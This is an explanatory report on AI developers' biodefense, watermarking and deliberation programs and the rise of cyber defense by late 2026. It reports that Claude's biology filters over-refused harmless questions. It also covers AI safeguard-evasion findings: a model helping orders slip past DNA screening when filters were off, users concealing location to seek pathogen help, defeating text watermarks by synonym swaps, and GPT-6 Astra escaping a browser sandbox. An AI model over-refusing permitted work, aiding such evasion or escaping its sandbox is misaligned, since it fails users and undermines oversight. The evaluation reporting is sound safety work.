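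The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to add GPT-Rosalind to a protein-engineering system to speed up the screening of mutant enzymes, altered versions of the proteins that drive chemical reactions in cells. Some of these enzymes might become treatments, and others could help the laboratory understand a new threat.

CEPI, the vaccine coalition, had the most urgent use. When the program launched, an outbreak of the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola was under way in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, and the World Health Organization had declared it an international emergency on May 17. Buntz reports that no vaccine against this strain was licensed. CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for initial use within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. OpenAI said that CEPI would have access to GPT-Rosalind but didn't say which part of vaccine development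 the model would speed up.

Buntz describes an earlier experiment with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, as OpenAI's most concrete public laboratory result up to that time. In February 2026, the two companies reported that an automated laboratory directed by GPT-5 had cut the cost of making proteins without living cells by about 40 percent. Cheaper proteins could help with diagnostics or vaccines, but the experiment was not a biodefense project. It tested a whole system, including robots and people who prepared samples, rather than GPT-5 alone.

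OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced results from any of the four partners. The partners could have published technical work without mentioning OpenAI, and Livermore may have reasons to keep some of its work secret.

### The action plan of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, OpenAI turned these efforts into a longer-term plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, which has five parts: trusted access, medical countermeasures, early warning, preparation and response, and measurement of the results.

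GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense are the first examples of trusted access and of support for countermeasures. The plan also mentions a separate route for government partners, with authorized users, protected data and expert review of the model's scientific work. The plan rules out using the model for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or contagious.

OpenAI wants to support metagenomic sequencing for early warning. This method reads all the genetic material in a sample, so a laboratory doesn't have to decide in advance which pathogen to look for. AI could flag unusual sequences and compare them with hospital, farm and environmental data. Experts would still need to determine whether a flagged sequence came from a new threat or a harmless microbe that nobody had recorded.

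The plan also covers defenses that work without a drug or vaccine, such as better masks, cleaner indoor air and infection control. These can protect people from many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has identified yet. AI might help design better air filters, but someone has to make them and install them in thousands of buildings.

OpenAI says in the plan that people should judge its work by stronger institutions, faster scientific response, better countermeasures and earlier warning, not just by better models or new programs. By this standard, releasing GPT-Rosalind is only a beginning. But the plan contains no budget, deadline or numerical target. OpenAI could have promised, for example, to measure how many days earlier a health agency detects a simulated outbreak when it uses GPT-Rosalind. The plan proposes testing AI in preparedness exercises, so OpenAI could still publish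 such a figure.

OpenAI also acknowledges that "biology is physical" and asks governments to fund testing, manufacturing and delivery. But according to Buntz, the Trump administration's 2027 budget request would cut the federal office for health emergencies by $356 million and end a program that prepares hospitals for disasters, though it spared work on medical countermeasures and the national stockpile. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) called for the White House to rebuild its own biodefense staff and update its strategies. An early AI warning would be much less useful if no office were ready to act on it.

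### Synthesis screening and the open letter

On the day OpenAI published its plan, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked the US Congress in an open letter to require synthesis screening. The letter appears in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, a policy group that helped organize it. FAI says that Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed.

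The *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, reprinted by GEN, called on lawmakers to make screening mandatory for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. The equipment matters because a laboratory with its own machine doesn't have to order from a supplier. The letter also called for recordkeeping, which could help investigators trace a dangerous sequence to its buyer.

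The signers warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to obtaining biological weapons "will meaningfully erode." US Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted this warning in a letter to the White House science office about AI and the trade in synthetic DNA. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out in Fortune that the AI companies were helping to create the danger they described.

DNA manufacturers' support for mandatory screening weakens the objection that the AI companies were asking another industry to pay for protection against their own products. Careful suppliers have a good reason to want a law, since without one a customer they turn away can go to a competitor that doesn't check. Mandatory screening would also work whichever AI model, if any, a would-be attacker had used.

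The letter doesn't seem to have produced a federal requirement yet. NTI writes that the executive branch has designed a workable system for federally funded science and that Congress could extend the rules to everyone else. So the developers' clearest contribution to synthesis screening has been political support. Fourth Eon's test of GPT-Rosalind could improve the screening itself, but nobody has published a figure for it.

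A model could also weaken screening by helping a customer get an order past it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for this before OpenAI released the model in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused such requests when OpenAI turned off the separate filters around the model. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time. With the full production safeguards on, every version refused throughout the tests. This is good evidence that outside testing improved a safeguard. The improvement protects screening from OpenAI's model but does not help it catch other threats.

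Progress on early detection and hardened infrastructure is harder to identify. OpenAI has supported detection through Valthos and Rosalind Biodefense. On infrastructure, it has mostly suggested ideas, such as cleaner air, and offered model access to people who want to work on them.

### Anthropic

By late 2026, Anthropic had released biological safeguards but apparently no major application dedicated to biodefense. Its work on biological threats consisted mainly of measuring how much its models could help an attacker and blocking dangerous requests.

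Anthropic ran several controlled trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a hypothetical biological weapon. Some participants had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude without its safeguards. Biodefense experts then graded the plans. The comparison shows how much Claude adds to what people could find anyway, which helps Anthropic decide how strict its safeguards should be.

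In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of suspicious biological research. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that the users had hidden their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic blocked them but didn't know whether they were trying to develop a deadly pathogen, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

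These five cases are the closest any of the three companies has publicly come to detecting a biological threat. They are still examples of a safeguard, because Anthropic was monitoring its own users, not looking for signs of an outbreak. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's analysis of the cases, stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no law limits such use of AI.

Anthropic's filters also hindered biologists with good intentions. Claude Fable 5 hands risky questions to a weaker model, and at first it did the same with many harmless ones. Anthropic retrained the filter in August 2026, cutting these handoffs on harmless biology questions by roughly 85 percent, according to the trade outlet Forkast. A patient could now ask about laboratory results with much less trouble. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still handed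 off questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and so wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

SecureBio found a similar problem in the fall with BioTIER, a set of 542 questions written by biologists. The questions fall into three groups: the most dangerous topics, risky topics that verified researchers should be able to discuss, and biology that should be open to everyone. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered about 37 percent of the harmless questions in October and still only 57 percent in early November.

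Trusted access could solve this problem for professionals, and Anthropic had begun to offer it. *Expanding support for scientists* (August 2026) describes a program, developed with the US government, that gives life scientists access to a Mythos model. The program had enrolled its first participants. A vaccine developer could benefit greatly, but the program is for life science in general, and Anthropic hadn't reported any results for biodefense.

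Anthropic also supports biology through broader programs. Researchers in any field can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. In June 2026, the company introduced Claude Science, an app that brings common research tools together (*Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available*, 2026). According to DIGIT, it also offered up to $30,000 in credits each to as many as 50 projects that use the app, with an initial emphasis on biology and medicine. The total is at most $1.5 million. The projects were to run from September 1 to December 1, so any findings would have had little time to appear by early December.

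Anthropic also joined the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science with AI. It planned to provide Claude and a team of engineers who could build agents for the department's highest-priority problems. Some of these agents might be useful for biodefense, since the department oversees Livermore and other laboratories that work on biological threats.

There may be one exception to the lack of a dedicated tool. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Targets AI-Driven Biology with gget Virus Tool* describes a program for retrieving virus data that could save time during an outbreak, when researchers studying a new virus need to collect and compare earlier sequences quickly. But the article is weak evidence, and it gives no example of a health agency using the program in an emergency.

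### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has made scientific models that biodefense researchers can use, but it is less clear what it has done specifically for biodefense. Its best-known biological model, AlphaFold, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which vaccine designers can use to look for a part of a virus that antibodies could attach to. AlphaFold is available to researchers through a public website, so it is far easier to access than GPT-Rosalind.

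AlphaFold is a general research tool, so counting every discovery that involved it as a biodefense result would be misleading. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) lists AlphaFold among the tools that are changing people's ability to understand and engineer biology, and says this change also makes biological weapons easier to create.

At least one AI lab also appears to be working on tracing AI-designed biology. NTI praises a system called SynthID Bio from "a major frontier AI lab" that it doesn't name, presumably Google DeepMind, which uses the name SynthID for its watermarks in AI-generated content. If SynthID Bio similarly marks biological designs, it could help a DNA supplier or investigator recognize a sequence that came from a particular model. It wouldn't identify designs from models without the watermark, and the watermark alone wouldn't show that a sequence was dangerous.

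Google DeepMind's chief executive also signed the letter on synthesis screening. The company doesn't appear to have announced a biodefense access program like OpenAI's, although it may well do relevant work under broader scientific partnerships. There is too little evidence to say that it has no defensive application in biology.

### Promises and measured results

The table includes efforts by all three companies. "None known" means that no result for biodefense appears to be public.

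| Company | Promise or aim | What it did | Stage in late 2026 | Measured result for biodefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hold a biodefense summit | Held it in July 2025 | Completed; not a tool | None known |
| OpenAI | Help biosecurity startups | Invested in Valthos and Red Queen Bio | Funded | None known |
| OpenAI | Give vetted institutions stronger biology models | Released GPT-Rosalind | Open to approved users | None known; good scores on general research tests |
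| OpenAI | Help partners build biodefense tools | Gave them free use of GPT-Rosalind | Open to approved users | None known |
| OpenAI | Improve early warning, diagnosis and response | Published a plan and invited projects | Announced, apart from the access and investments above | None known |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Make synthesis screening mandatory | Their leaders signed an open letter | Political support; not a tool | No federal requirement for all suppliers known |
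| Anthropic | Give biologists access to restricted models | Enrolled the first life scientists | Open to approved users | None known |
| Anthropic | Support scientific research | Offered credits and Claude Science | Funded; the app is available | None known |
| Google DeepMind | Advance biology with AI | Released AlphaFold | Generally available | None known that isolates its effect on biodefense |

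OpenAI has the clearest biodefense program of the three, and it delivered what it promised in 2025. But most of the entries in the table are for access or funding, not working defenses. OpenAI's partners, such as Fourth Eon and Lawrence Livermore, are doing the most specific defensive work.

### How soon could results appear?

The lack of results means different things for screening, early warning and medicine.

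Fourth Eon could gather evidence within weeks on whether GPT-Rosalind improves its screening. It could run its system with and without the model on a mixture of harmless sequences and safe stand-ins for dangerous ones, then report how many stand-ins each version caught and how many harmless sequences it flagged. The company has had about six months since the program's launch, so the lack of a public figure is a little disappointing. It may have a good reason to keep the details private, since a list of sequences that slipped through would help an attacker.

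A real outbreak that could test an early warning system may not occur for years. Developers could get evidence within months by replaying data from a past outbreak and checking when the system would have raised an alarm. A fair test would also count false alarms in ordinary weeks, because health agencies will soon ignore a system that raises them often. More than a year has passed since Valthos's funding became public, which is enough time for such a test but perhaps not for a nationwide system.

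Medical countermeasures take much longer. OpenAI says that a new drug in the United States typically needs 10 to 15 years from the discovery of a biological target to approval. GPT-Rosalind was less than eight months old in early December, so it was too soon to expect an approved drug from it. Vaccines can be faster in an emergency, but the first widely authorized COVID-19 vaccine still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, with enormous funding and years of earlier research behind it. Rosalind Biodefense had existed for only about six months by early December.

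Useful evidence can appear long before a drug or vaccine is approved. A partner could report that GPT-Rosalind had suggested a molecule that protected infected animals, or that a project had chosen its vaccine candidate in three weeks instead of three months. The best evidence would come from comparing similar teams with and without the model. Without that comparison, it would be unclear whether a successful team could have worked just as quickly with a general model or its existing software.

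Even after good laboratory results, the slowest steps would remain. A model can suggest a thousand vaccine designs in an afternoon, but people still have to test them for safety, manufacture the best one and get it to patients. Scharfman and Strahle argue that physical defenses don't scale up as quickly as AI does, which is also part of why biology lagged behind cyber defense. It would be reasonable to expect figures from screening tests, simulated outbreaks and early laboratory work by mid-2027. If OpenAI and its partners still had none by then, the limited time since launch would be a much weaker excuse.

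## What became of the plans to label AI content and to help groups decide?

Labels for AI-made content have spread much further than the biodefense tools. By October 2026, more than 180 billion images and videos carried Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, and anyone could check a file for it. The three companies also studied how AI could help large groups make decisions, but that work mostly led to research papers or changes to the companies' own rules.

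Labeling is partly a safeguard, because a developer normally labels the output of its own models. A tool that lets outsiders check for those labels is closer to a defensive application.

### Signed records and watermarks

If someone uses an AI image generator to make a picture of a collapsed bridge, the generator can attach a record to the file identifying the product that made it. A cryptographic signature lets anyone confirm who issued the record and that nobody has changed it. The usual format is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry group that Google joined in 2024.

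A signed record can hold useful details, such as how someone edited the picture, but it is only attached to the picture. A screenshot does not copy it, and uploading the picture or changing its file format can destroy it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthID-Image* that it is also trivial to remove on purpose.

SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, instead makes tiny changes to the picture itself, which people can't see but a detector can. It adds them after the picture is generated, so it works with any company's image generator.

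A text watermark has to affect the model's choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the model gives each word an even chance. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for choosing between them. In its simplest version, a secret key and the four preceding tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every candidate word. The model draws two words at random and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random.

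If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins unless both draws are "grey," so its chance rises from 50 to 75 percent. After different words, the scores might be reversed, so the method favors neither word in the long run.

Anyone with the key can recompute the scores. In ordinary text, the words' scores would average about 0.5. If every word in a watermarked text had been an even choice like this one, the average would be 0.625. Ordinary text could easily reach that average by chance over 20 words, but almost never over 200. Google DeepMind generally used 30 rounds of this contest per word in its experiments, which gives more evidence than a single round.

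If only one word is right, as after "2 + 2 =", both draws produce the same word and the choice carries no signal. Watermarks are therefore weaker in mathematics, code and factual text. They don't seem to make the writing worse. In Google DeepMind's live test of nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses did not differ significantly.

### SynthID's growth

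Google DeepMind announced SynthID for images in August 2023, and by the time of the 2024 paper SynthID was also marking Gemini's text. In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues reported that it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Only trusted testers could use the verification service then. A month later, Google let people check images in the Gemini app and said SynthID had marked more than 20 billion items (*How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*).

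The total then grew much faster. In May 2026 it was more than 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio, as Tarre (2026) reported in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*. It has since reached 180 billion images and videos, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), an increase of roughly half a billion a day.

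On October 7, 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone. Journalists and other selected testers had been using it for more than a year (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Kohli's announcement, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026), described a standalone platform for content from Google and its industry partners. It accepts images, video and audio but not text. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Korean internet company Kakao among the partners, with Apple to follow.

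The shared detector goes further than the companies' 2023 pledge, which required checking tools only for each company's own systems. A journalist with a suspicious picture no longer has to try each of these companies' checkers in turn. But the detector will find nothing if a forger uses an open-weight image model that adds no watermark.

Someone could also try to add a watermark to a real photograph so that people dismiss it as fake. Gowal and colleagues tried to make this and other attacks difficult and expensive, but say perfect security is impossible.

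Google has published how many files carry the mark, but it doesn't appear to have published how many people check files, or how often a check has exposed a deceptive picture before it spread. SynthID has reached general availability, but there's no public evidence yet that it reduces harm.

### OpenAI's classifier and its delayed watermark

OpenAI tried to identify AI-written text without a watermark. In January 2023 it released a classifier, a model trained to tell human writing from the output of several companies' AI systems. On a set of difficult English texts, it identified 26 percent of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the human-written ones, according to The FPS Review's *OpenAI Shelves AI Classifier for "Low Rate of Accuracy"*.

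A classifier with these rates would be close to useless in a classroom. If AI wrote ten of 100 essays, the classifier would flag about three of those and wrongly flag about eight written by students. It might have done better on ordinary essays than on the difficult set. But OpenAI withdrew it on July 20, 2023, because of its low accuracy, according to a note on *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

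By August 2024, OpenAI's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year, but staff disagreed about releasing them. According to The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, some users had told the company they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark.

OpenAI moved earlier on images, and began adding Content Credentials to pictures from DALL·E 3 in 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID and opened a preview of a public checker, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Audio followed in July. The checker looks only for signs of OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, warns that a negative result doesn't rule out AI, because the signals may have been lost or the file may have come from another company's model.

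OpenAI finally released a text watermark, textGrain, on October 5, 2026. The company described it in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* as a response to the European Union's AI Act. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU would carry the watermark within weeks, and that business customers anywhere could switch it on for text generated through the API. Only approved researchers and expert organizations can use the detector, because OpenAI is worried about missed watermarks and false accusations.

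### Anthropic and the European deadline

Anthropic had committed to little under the 2023 pledge. In August 2026, it announced its own text watermark, based on Google DeepMind's published method. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

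Anthropic watermarks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. It also attaches Content Credentials to images and some other files that Claude produces, and offers a free tool for checking them. The text detector was still in private preview in December, open to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some other eligible organizations.

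The law seems to explain the timing better than the 2023 promises do. Since August 2, 2026, the EU has required developers to make AI-generated text, audio, images and video detectable by machine, according to CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules*. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that older models had until December 2 to comply. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes a voluntary code with more detailed measures, which the European Commission published in June. Anthropic says it and about 190 others signed the code. Google is the exception, since it was watermarking Gemini's text almost two years before the rule applied.

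| Company | Pictures and sound | Text | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID, with a detector open to everyone | SynthID in Gemini | The public detector does not accept text |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials for images and SynthID for images and audio; public checker | Eligible text in the EU; optional for API customers | Approved researchers and expert organizations |
| Anthropic | Content Credentials on supported files; free checker | Supported models, worldwide | Eligible organizations, in private preview |

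### How well the labels survive editing

OpenAI's own tests show that a text watermark can go undetected, especially in short passages. A detector set to wrongly flag about 1 percent of unmarked text recognized about 80 percent of watermarked psychology passages that were 200 tokens long (roughly 150 words) and about 95 percent of those that were 400 tokens long. It did substantially worse on mathematical text.

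In a separate test on 400-token passages, OpenAI replaced some words with synonyms. Detection fell from 92 percent to 66 percent when it replaced a tenth of the words, and to 17 percent when it replaced a quarter, according to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带"暗号"*, an article in China Science Daily. A propagandist could do the same in seconds by asking a model without a watermark to reword the text. Text watermarks therefore work much better when nobody is trying to hide that AI wrote the text.

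Even at the 1 percent error rate, a university that checked 10,000 essays by students who had never used AI would wrongly flag about 100 of them. A correct detection can also mislead, because a watermark doesn't show who had the ideas. If Claude translated a person's press release, the translation would carry the watermark throughout, since Claude chose every word. If Claude only lightly proofread the release, there might be too little of the watermark to detect.

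Image watermarks are sturdier. OpenAI says they can survive changes such as screenshots better than signed records do. Gowal and colleagues report that the version of SynthID they offer to partners beat other published methods across many common edits. Both companies use the system they describe, so a test by outsiders determined to remove the watermark would be stronger evidence.

### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI

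The developers also hoped that AI could help people with different values find rules they could all accept. This is a less direct defense than a software patch or a vaccine, but a society that can't agree on what to do will respond badly to almost any threat.

OpenAI's nonprofit launched Democratic Inputs to AI in May 2023, a week before the Cybersecurity Grant Program. It offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide how AI systems should behave. The $1 million total matched the cybersecurity program's first fund. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and OpenAI published the ten winners' results in January 2024.

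One of the ten teams combined online group discussions with GPT-4. Participants wrote their views and voted on one another's, and the model turned the points with support across different groups into draft policies, which experts and the public then refined. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya and colleagues (2023) tested this process by developing policies on how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. The process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000. Between 75 and 81 percent of people supported the resulting policies, with at least 70 percent support in every demographic group the team measured, including age groups and political parties.

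Another team, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans divisive questions, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each person about the values behind their answer, and participants then judged which values were wiser in that situation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports that 89 percent considered the result fair, even if the group had not judged their own value the wisest.

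Both results are encouraging, but people may find it easier to agree on how a chatbot should behave than on taxes or a war, where the decision will leave some of them worse off. Support for a policy also doesn't show that the policy is good.

OpenAI created a team to continue this work, and in August 2025 it reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the public document that describes the behavior it wants. The answers largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of the parts that didn't match. The program thus became a way for OpenAI to consult the public about its own rules, though OpenAI still decided which suggestions to accept. It doesn't appear to have released a tool that other groups, such as city councils, could use for their own decisions.

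### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, and published it in October 2023. At the time, the company trained Claude partly on a constitution, a list of principles that the model used to judge its own answers. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an open-source voting platform, to propose principles and vote on other people's, submitting 1,127 statements and casting more than 38,000 votes.

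The researchers built a public constitution from statements with broad support across both main opinion groups. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own version. The public put more weight on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and that people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, including age, disability and religion. The experiment compared only two models, so it can't show which principles reduced the bias.

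The public constitution never replaced Anthropic's own, but in 2024 the company added one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. That was a small effect for an exercise with more than 1,000 proposals, though it reached a widely used product.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts a statement that the members of a divided group might all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of experiments that tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain.

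In a typical session, about five people each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system then ran a simulated election with these rankings and showed the group the winners. The participants criticized the leading statement, and the system drafted new versions that took their objections into account.

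Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided after the process. The successful statements incorporated the minority's objections while still reflecting the majority's view. The team found similar effects in a virtual citizens' assembly with participants chosen to resemble the British population.

The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the 56 percent doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional mediator. The participants also never talked to one another, and the system didn't check their facts, so a group could have agreed on a well-written statement that was wrong.

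Google DeepMind published code that lets programmers run a version of the system with other language models, but doesn't appear to have turned the system into a product. A town that wanted to use it would need someone to set it up and run the sessions.

### Where deliberation tools reached the public

The clearest exception comes from Jigsaw, another part of Google, which works on threats to open societies. It has released open-source tools that use language models to sort and summarize thousands of public comments. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, used them with Polis to ask residents about the city's next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part, proposing about 4,000 ideas and casting more than a million votes. The tools summarized what people thought and where they agreed, which is a more modest task than drafting a compromise.

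| Project | Main participants | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Democratic Inputs to AI | Ten teams, each with its own participants | Research, then public consultation on OpenAI's own rules |
| Anthropic: Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Research, plus one principle in Claude's constitution |
| Google DeepMind: Habermas Machine | More than 5,000 people in Britain | Research, with public code but apparently no product |
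| Google's Jigsaw: tools for summarizing comments | Nearly 8,000 people in Bowling Green | Open-source tools that a city has used |

Jigsaw's tools show that AI for group decisions can be used outside experiments, but their use is still tiny compared with SynthID's. A developer can watermark every picture its models make without anyone else's help, whereas a deliberation tool needs a group with a decision to make, people willing to spend an evening on it, and an official who will act on the result. In Bowling Green, the local government had a plan to write and could use the answers. Most of the participants in the developers' experiments had no decision to make after the session.

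## Why did cyber defense come to dominate?

Cyber defense probably came to dominate because AI agents can check much of their work on software within minutes, and because the developers already sold coding tools to companies that also pay for security. Fear of AI-driven attacks explains the size of the 2026 programs better than it explains why the work began.

### The size of the imbalance

| | Cyber defense | Biodefense |
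|---|---|---|
| Tools | Codex Security, Claude Security, OSS Scanner, CodeMender, Big Sleep, Magika and others | GPT-Rosalind, a general model for life science |
| Access programs | OpenAI's Daybreak, Anthropic's three levels of access, Google's restricted version of CodeMender | Rosalind Biodefense; Anthropic's program for life scientists in general |
| Announced sums | About $1.15 billion, mostly in credits and support | No published total; OpenAI joined two investment rounds worth $45 million |

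The cyber total is the sum of what the three companies have announced since 2023, and most of it is OpenAI's $1 billion subsidy. If the OpenAI Foundation spent 5 percent of its $25 billion for health and AI resilience on biodefense, that would add $1.25 billion to the biodefense figure, more than the whole cyber total.

Cyber defense may also look further ahead than it is because its results are easy to count. Mozilla could announce that it had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped one of its partner banks stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A health agency that prevents an outbreak can't give a similar figure, because nobody knows how many people would have fallen ill.

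But the ease of counting software flaws can't explain most of the gap between cyber defense and biodefense, because the number of tools and the money committed don't depend on how many flaws anyone has found. If AlphaFold and Claude Science counted as biodefense, the biology column would be longer, but it would still lack a finished system that a health agency could use to watch for outbreaks. Easy counting may also have helped cause the gap, since a team that finds flaws can show its managers progress within a week.

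### Code is easy to test

If developers choose work that is easy to test, their best results within cybersecurity should come on tasks that can be checked automatically. Most of the evidence fits this prediction. Google built its first vulnerability-finding agent around crashes that a separate program could confirm, and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used automated tests to judge patches. Automatic checks also help with training, because a model can try thousands of times to find a flaw and learn from a clear result each time.

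A vaccine designer gets far fewer clear results, because someone has to make each candidate, give it to animals and wait, and most later steps are slower still. OpenAI says useful progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing, clinical systems and public-health operations, among other things.

OpenAI's 2023 list of project ideas shows a similar pattern within cybersecurity. The company released something for five of the six ideas about making or repairing software. It built nothing specific for honeypots, which can be shown to work only when an attacker falls for one. One exception to the pattern is using AI to move programs to a memory-safe language. OpenAI has no dedicated tool for this, although automatic tests can also check the results.

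The explanation also does not account well for DNA screening and outbreak warning systems, the parts of biodefense that can be tested on computers. Neither requires a vaccine factory, but the developers have left both mainly to partners and startups.

The models' biology skills also did not lag behind their cyber skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test of general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques on which people with biology PhDs average 40 to 50 percent. A model first beat them in 2024. In 2025, the institute first tested a model that could complete cyber tasks meant for experts with more than ten years of experience.

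The difference between these two milestones supports the explanation. A model that breaks into a test system has done something close to a security tester's job, but when a model correctly answers a question about an experiment, someone still has to run the experiment.

### The cyber threat became urgent

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly cite the danger of attacks as the reason for their cyber programs. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Project Glasswing out of concern that Mythos could make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and more than 100 other companies later jointly warned that defenses had to be in place before such attacks became common.

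Government tests support the warnings. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is nearly a threefold increase in a year. In February 2026, it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

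These estimates are rough because only six of the institute's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the times for most tasks are experts' guesses rather than measurements. But METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can handle, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software work in general.

The institute also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defenses and takes 32 steps to complete. In tests published in May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. In both ranges, the model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending.

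The next range, described in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), was a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute's chief executive said he and his colleagues had expected the range to hold much longer.

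Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An attacker with the public version would have a harder time. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones.

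OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September, the first time it had given a model that rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. The institute says its own results support the rating.

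### Biology reached its danger threshold first

If danger alone produced defensive tools, biology should have had them first. The table shows when each field reached its main milestones.

| Date | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | | OpenAI opens its grant program |
| 2024 | A model beats PhD holders on the institute's test | Google starts its defense initiative; Big Sleep finds its first flaw in SQLite |
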